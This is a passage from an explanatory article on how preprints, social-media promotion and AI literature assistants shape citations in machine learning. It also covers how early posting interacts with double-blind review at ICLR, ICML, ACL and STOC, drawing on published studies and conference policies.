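Before this correction, sharing was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of a paper being in the more cited half and a nine-point higher chance of it being in the top tenth. The corrected estimates were smaller but still clearly above zero. The study concludes that sharing helps the most cited papers least. In relative terms it may help them most, since nine points is a large increase when only about one paper in ten can be in the top tenth.

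Weissburg and colleagues, however, cite two randomised trials in other fields, neither of which found that promoting papers on social media significantly increased citations. The promotion in those trials may have reached far fewer of the right readers than AK does. Older evidence suggests that wide publicity can increase citations. Haque and Ginsparg describe a study of research articles covered by a newspaper. Those it covered in normal times gained citations, but those it wrote about during a strike, when it couldn't distribute its stories, did not.

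### AI assistants that choose what to read

Researchers increasingly ask language models what to read, and the models tend to suggest highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models. The median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the four fields studied had 50 to 100.

This comparison exaggerates the bias because people also mostly cite popular papers. In the example of ten unequal papers, the average paper has ten citations, but the average citation goes to a paper with about 31. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) makes a fairer comparison between models and people filling the same kind of reference. The models still chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose.

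AI models still favor the same few papers when citation counts are hidden. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave 11 models random sets of 30 papers and let each model choose up to ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors were invented, the years were altered and the citation counts were removed. The models concentrated on the same small group of papers far more than random choice would have. Some of those papers may have been better, but if most researchers use similar models, even a mild shared preference could shift a lot of attention.

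AI models can also follow each other's choices. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), AI agents that could see what earlier agents had chosen selected fewer papers overall, and papers that started with randomly assigned popularity kept a large advantage. This resembles the lasting gain from being listed in a lucky position on arXiv.

Better search can spread attention across more papers. A system in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) read a whole paper, wrote its own search terms and followed chains of references. It found roughly ten times as much of the relevant literature as a simple keyword search. Such a system could show readers obscure papers they would otherwise miss, provided it doesn't rank those papers low in its final results.

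Designers of recommendation tools choose how to rank papers. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), a tool for finding promising new papers, gives weight to authors' records as well as to relevance. This made its monthly top tenth better at predicting which papers would soon be highly cited, by 3.8 percentage points for May to August and 1.1 for September and October. But if many people used such a tool, known authors would gain citations partly because it had recommended their papers, and its predictions would look better as a result.

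### Authors outside famous institutions

The best argument that open posting helps unknown authors is that waiting for acceptance before posting is worse for them. Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020) make this case in *ArXiving Before Submission Helps Everyone*. Waiting for a conference does more harm to a student with no publications than to a professor with 200. If each submission has a 20% chance of acceptance, a paper has about an even chance of being rejected three times in a row. Famous laboratories also have experienced writers and plenty of computing power, which help them through peer review whether or not they post early.

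Their examples include SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network that ICLR rejected for limited novelty although it already had more than 100 citations. It had almost 3,000 by 2020 without ever appearing in a conference or journal. Leslie Smith's work on training networks faster was also rejected, until the team behind the fast.ai software library read one of his preprints and added the method to their code. But these are successes that people remember, so they can't show how often a preprint by an unknown author goes unread.

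Another of their examples supports both sides. In June 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel posted a paper that included a mathematical function for neural networks. ICLR rejected the paper, and few people noticed the function. It became popular only when a group at a famous laboratory, Google Brain, proposed it in 2017 under the name Swish. The earlier preprint let Hendrycks and Gimpel prove that they had been first, and the main software libraries now use their name for the function, SiLU.

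Other evidence suggests that visibility varies by country. AK and Komatsuzaki mostly shared papers with American affiliations, even as China's share of AI preprints was rising. Some of these American-affiliated papers, though, came from people working abroad for American organisations. arXiv's neutral rule of first come, first served also had a geographical bias. The old deadline fell between about one and five in the morning in India, China, Korea and Japan, so few authors there submitted in time for the top of the list.

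A good position may also have brought Asian papers fewer extra citations. In the more mathematical branch of particle physics, European papers that reached first place by chance had a median of 12 citations, compared with 8 for those in the middle of the list. For Asian papers, the median was 8 in both positions. Only about 80 Asian papers reached first place this way, so the difference could be luck, but it would also fit with readers being less likely to follow up when they see an unfamiliar name.

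AI assistants might be fairer than people in some respects. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which language models favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues, but were less biased by country and gender than human citation patterns are. This could help a good paper from an unknown university once it has some citations, which a new preprint does not.

Most unknown authors are probably better off posting than waiting, because even a preprint with few readers reaches more people than an unposted manuscript. The main exception is an author whose chances in peer review depend on reviewers not knowing who wrote the paper. Famous authors may gain even more from posting, so the gap between unknown and famous authors could widen even as both benefit.

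## Preprints and anonymous peer review

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers, mainly so that reviewers won't favour famous people and institutions. But they let authors post the same paper on arXiv under their own names, and a reviewer who comes across that copy knows who wrote the paper.

It isn't certain how much reviewers favour well-known authors. At WSDM, a conference on web search, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared reviewers who could see authors' names with reviewers who couldn't, and found that the first group favoured well-known authors and universities. But Stelmakh and others later showed that the study's statistical test could report a bias half the time when there was none, as Mishkin and colleagues point out. Madden and DeWitt (2006) found no such bias at a database conference.

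### How reviewers learn who wrote a paper

A reviewer may have seen a paper before the conference assigns it, perhaps in arXiv's daily list, on social media or at a seminar. Careful reviewing can also lead to the preprint. An assistant professor told Zhou and colleagues that a reviewer who searches for related work using keywords from the submission may well find the submission itself.

Anonymity would be incomplete even without preprints, because some reviewers correctly guess who wrote a paper. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, describe a study that asked reviewers at three double-blind conferences to name the authors. Reviewers offered no guess in 70% to 86% of reviews. When they did guess, they got at least one author right 72% to 85% of the time. Reviewers therefore correctly identified an author in between about a tenth and a quarter of all reviews.

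Other reviewers look the paper up. In an anonymous, one-question survey in 2021, Rastogi and colleagues asked reviewers at ICML and at EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation, whether they had deliberately searched online for any of their assigned papers. At ICML, 269 of the 753 respondents (36%) said they had, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC.

Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, compared with 51% at EC. Rastogi and colleagues think the true share of reviewers who searched may be higher, since those who had might prefer not to say so. If nobody who ignored the survey had searched, the shares would be 6% at ICML and 22% at EC. Searching also doesn't always succeed, because only about a third of the ICML submissions were on arXiv before reviewing ended.

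Neither conference had a clear rule against searching in 2021. ICML now tells reviewers not to search, but some probably still do. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers who were banned from using language models used one anyway.

### Which papers reviewers had already seen

Rastogi and colleagues also asked reviewers whether they had seen particular preprints outside the review process. ICML reviewers had to answer for the papers they were assessing. At EC, the question was optional and covered other papers close to the reviewer's interests. The researchers gave each paper the rank of its authors' best-ranked institution.

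| Share of answers in which the reviewer had seen the preprint | ICML 2021 | EC 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from top-ten institutions | 10.9% | 21.9% |
| Other papers | 7.2% | 18.3% |

A better rank was associated with slightly higher visibility, even after allowing for how long each paper had been online. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.06 at ICML and 0.05 at EC, though the EC result could be due to chance.

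These percentages are for a single reviewer, but each ICML preprint had about four. If reviewers came across papers independently of one another, 37% of the preprints from top-ten institutions and 26% of the others would have had at least one reviewer who had already seen them. The real figures are probably lower, because popular papers tend to reach several reviewers. Reviewers may also remember a paper but not its authors.

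### Three universities at ICLR 2020

Recognising the authors matters only if it changes the decision. ICLR is the best place to study this because it publishes the scores and decisions for rejected papers too. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, concentrated on the area chairs, who decide which papers to accept. They modelled the decisions at ICLR 2020 like this:

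log-odds of acceptance = starting level + a × average reviewer score + b × visible on arXiv

The last term is 1 if the paper was on arXiv within a week of the submission deadline and 0 otherwise. Dividing b by a gives the rise in average reviewer score equivalent to the gain from being on arXiv. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if posting had no effect.

| Papers from | Gain in reviewer points | p-value |
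|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| The rest of the top ten universities | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| All of the top ten together | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Institutions outside the top ten | 0.08 | 0.24 |

In this model, the gain for the first group is large enough to raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 86%. But Tran and colleagues singled out these three universities after finding that the same area chairs' decisions favoured them, so the evidence is weaker than if they had chosen the group in advance. Fame alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because in a similar model without the arXiv term, papers from Google and DeepMind had no advantage and papers from Microsoft had a penalty of half a point.

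The estimate could also be too high or too low. Area chairs read the authors' replies as well as the scores, so they may have had good reasons to prefer some of these papers. But if a reviewer recognised a famous author and gave a higher score, the estimate would leave out that bias, because the model uses scores as a sign of quality.

### Using citations to correct for quality

Elazar and colleagues estimated the total effect of early posting on acceptance, including any effect through reviewers' scores. They took 1,486 papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2022 that were on arXiv before the reviewing deadline, and matched each with one that wasn't, using 18 features that included the year, topic, number of authors, authors' citation records and institutions' ranks. After this matching alone, the papers posted early were about ten percentage points more likely to be accepted.

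However, the early papers also had about 2.1 times as many citations over three years as their matches. This suggests that they were better papers, in ways the 18 features didn't measure. To correct for this, Elazar and colleagues used a negative control outcome, which is a result that the hidden difference affects but the treatment doesn't. Here the treatment is early posting and the hidden difference is quality. The method works as follows:

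1. Choose an outcome that depends on quality but not on early posting. They chose whether a paper was highly cited, counting from the day it first appeared anywhere, so that early papers had no extra time.
2. Measure how much more often early papers were highly cited than their matches. Since posting supposedly can't cause this gap, quality must.
3. Assume that quality raises the chance of acceptance by the same number of percentage points.
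4. Subtract the citation gap from the acceptance gap. What remains is the estimated effect of early posting.

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Early papers | Matched papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Highly cited | 32% | 24% | 8 points |
| Estimated effect of early posting | | | 2 points |

They ran nine versions of the analysis, counting citations over one, two or three years and defining "highly cited" as the top half, quarter or tenth. The estimated effect was below four points in seven versions and not statistically significant in four. The two versions they trusted most, which used three years of citations and the stricter definitions, gave −2.6 and +2.2 points, and neither was clearly different from zero.

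The method assumes that early posting has no effect on citations, and nobody can check that with these data. If early posting attracts citations, step 4 subtracts too much and the true effect on acceptance is larger than estimated. The same problem arises if posting helps a paper get accepted and acceptance then brings it citations. Step 3 is also a strong assumption, since reviewers and later readers may value different things.

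Elazar and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between groups of authors. Before the correction for quality, the gain was smallest for the top ten institutions, at 2.4 points, against about 12 for everyone else. One corrected version showed a loss of 4.6 points for authors with few citations and a gain of 2.4 for those with the most. All these estimates are too uncertain to tell the groups apart. Elazar and colleagues describe the effect as constant across groups, but this claim is too strong because they could have missed a difference of several points.

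### Why the two ICLR studies can disagree

Tran and colleagues studied how area chairs treated papers with equal scores in a single year. Elazar and colleagues studied how early posting affected acceptance overall across five years, and corrected for quality in a different way. An average over all early papers could easily hide an advantage for a few universities. Suppose those universities wrote one in 20 of the early papers, and posting raised their chances of acceptance by 20 percentage points. This would raise the average for all early papers by only one percentage point.

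The result for the three universities could also be a fluke of one year, and the data from ICML 2021 give it little support. If seeing the names helped papers from prestigious institutions, the link between rank and acceptance should be stronger among papers that were online. Rastogi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 for those papers and 0.16 for the rest. This isn't conclusive, because authors chose what to post, but an advantage of around 0.67 points seems unlikely to be general. For most authors, posting early probably has little effect on acceptance.

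### What conferences allow

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language-processing conferences, tried to protect anonymity with a temporary ban on publicizing submitted papers. From a month before the submission deadline until reviewing ended, authors couldn't post a submitted paper, update an existing preprint or discuss the work online. They could still post a preprint before this period began.

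That exception was large. At ICML 2021, which had no such ban, authors posted 918 submissions online in the month before the deadline and 1,016 earlier. Reviewers had seen the two groups about equally often, 8.1% and 8.6% of the time. A rule like ACL's would have covered fewer than half of the preprints, and some authors would presumably have posted sooner in response.

ACL abolished the anonymity period on 12 January 2024, with immediate effect. Elazar and colleagues had released their preprint in June 2023, but they say they will probably never know whether it influenced the decision.

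ACL now lets authors post preprints at any time, as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR do, though an ICLR submission must not point to its preprint. Some venues elsewhere in computing were stricter when Rastogi and colleagues wrote. The networking conference INFOCOM, for example, didn't allow preprints before acceptance. The American Economic Association, by contrast, gave up double-blind review because it no longer kept authors anonymous.

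### Whether early posting hurts junior authors

The main argument for restricting preprints is fairness. One of the doctoral students in Zhou and colleagues' study believes that readers already favour famous groups. If so, preprints could bring that bias into peer review. An unknown author who posts early gives up the protection of anonymity and may get little publicity in return.

Mishkin and colleagues think a ban would hurt such authors more, partly because recruiters and talk organisers often find new researchers through preprints. Good papers can also wait a long time for acceptance. David Lowe first submitted his paper on SIFT, a method for matching images, in 1997, but no conference accepted it until 1999. It went on to be the most cited paper in computer vision for decades. A dated preprint also protects the author if a reviewer reads the unpublished paper and later has a similar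 idea without realising where it came from.

Mishkin and colleagues cite work by Bharadhwaj and others on ICLR in 2019 and 2020, which found that posting a preprint early was associated with an acceptance rate up to five percentage points higher for almost everyone, but three points lower for completely unknown authors. These are correlations, and famous authors may have posted their best papers. Mishkin and colleagues consider the three-point loss worth accepting even if it is real, and say that the randomness of reviewing is about ten times larger.

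Bad luck with reviewers tends to even out over many papers, whereas a bias of three points works against the same people every time. But a student who needs one publication to get a job can't wait for luck to even out, and would probably gain more from a public preprint than from a slightly better chance of acceptance.

Conferences could reduce the conflict without a ban. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that authors give the submission a different title and a reworded abstract, so that a search is less likely to find the preprint. Mishkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers write a first review before searching online. Both ideas are easy to adopt, though a reviewer who already knows the paper will still recognise it.

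### A theory conference that puts names on every paper

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, used double-blind review for its 2026 meeting, according to STOC's *General Information*. For 2027, however, all submissions are public and include their authors' names, and nobody may be an author on more than five.

The organisers made the change because, as they write in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They feared a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. The limit of five is meant to control the volume. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining it, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk.

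They gave three reasons for showing names. Authors should be willing to stand behind their work, the committee can more easily find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and the other new rules would be hard to apply to anonymous authors. Making the papers public should discourage people from submitting unfinished drafts. It also lets reviewers use language models without leaking a confidential paper.

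STOC's call for papers required authors to put each submission on arXiv first, but the organisers later decided to post the papers themselves and did not explain why. arXiv's new limit of two submissions a month would have made the original rule awkward for anyone with five papers and no co-authors to share the uploading.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list showed 1,665 just after the 2 November deadline. Some may have dropped out since, because under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* a paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50% and 66%, so STOC's rules didn't keep its growth below theirs. The total might have been higher without the rules.

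The organisers don't discuss whether reviewers will favour famous names. Theory may have less to lose than other fields, since about half of STOC's published papers were already on arXiv before the decision in 2017, and reviewers can check a proof whoever wrote it. But they still have to judge which results are important. They may also be more suspicious of a correct AI-assisted proof from a newcomer than of a similar one from a professor, though the video gives the newcomer a chance to show that they understand it.

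ICLR keeps double-blind review but publishes every paper's author names afterwards, because its organisers think anyone who asks for a reviewer's time should be willing to be publicly associated with the work. Each author may submit at most 20 papers, only one of which may have no author qualified to review. By STOC's count, ICLR still received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

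STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. Comparing them with earlier years' decisions won't isolate the effect of authors' names, because the number of papers and the use of AI changed at the same time. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are asking theorists what to change about reviewing at FOCS, another leading theory conference. They will take answers until 4 January.
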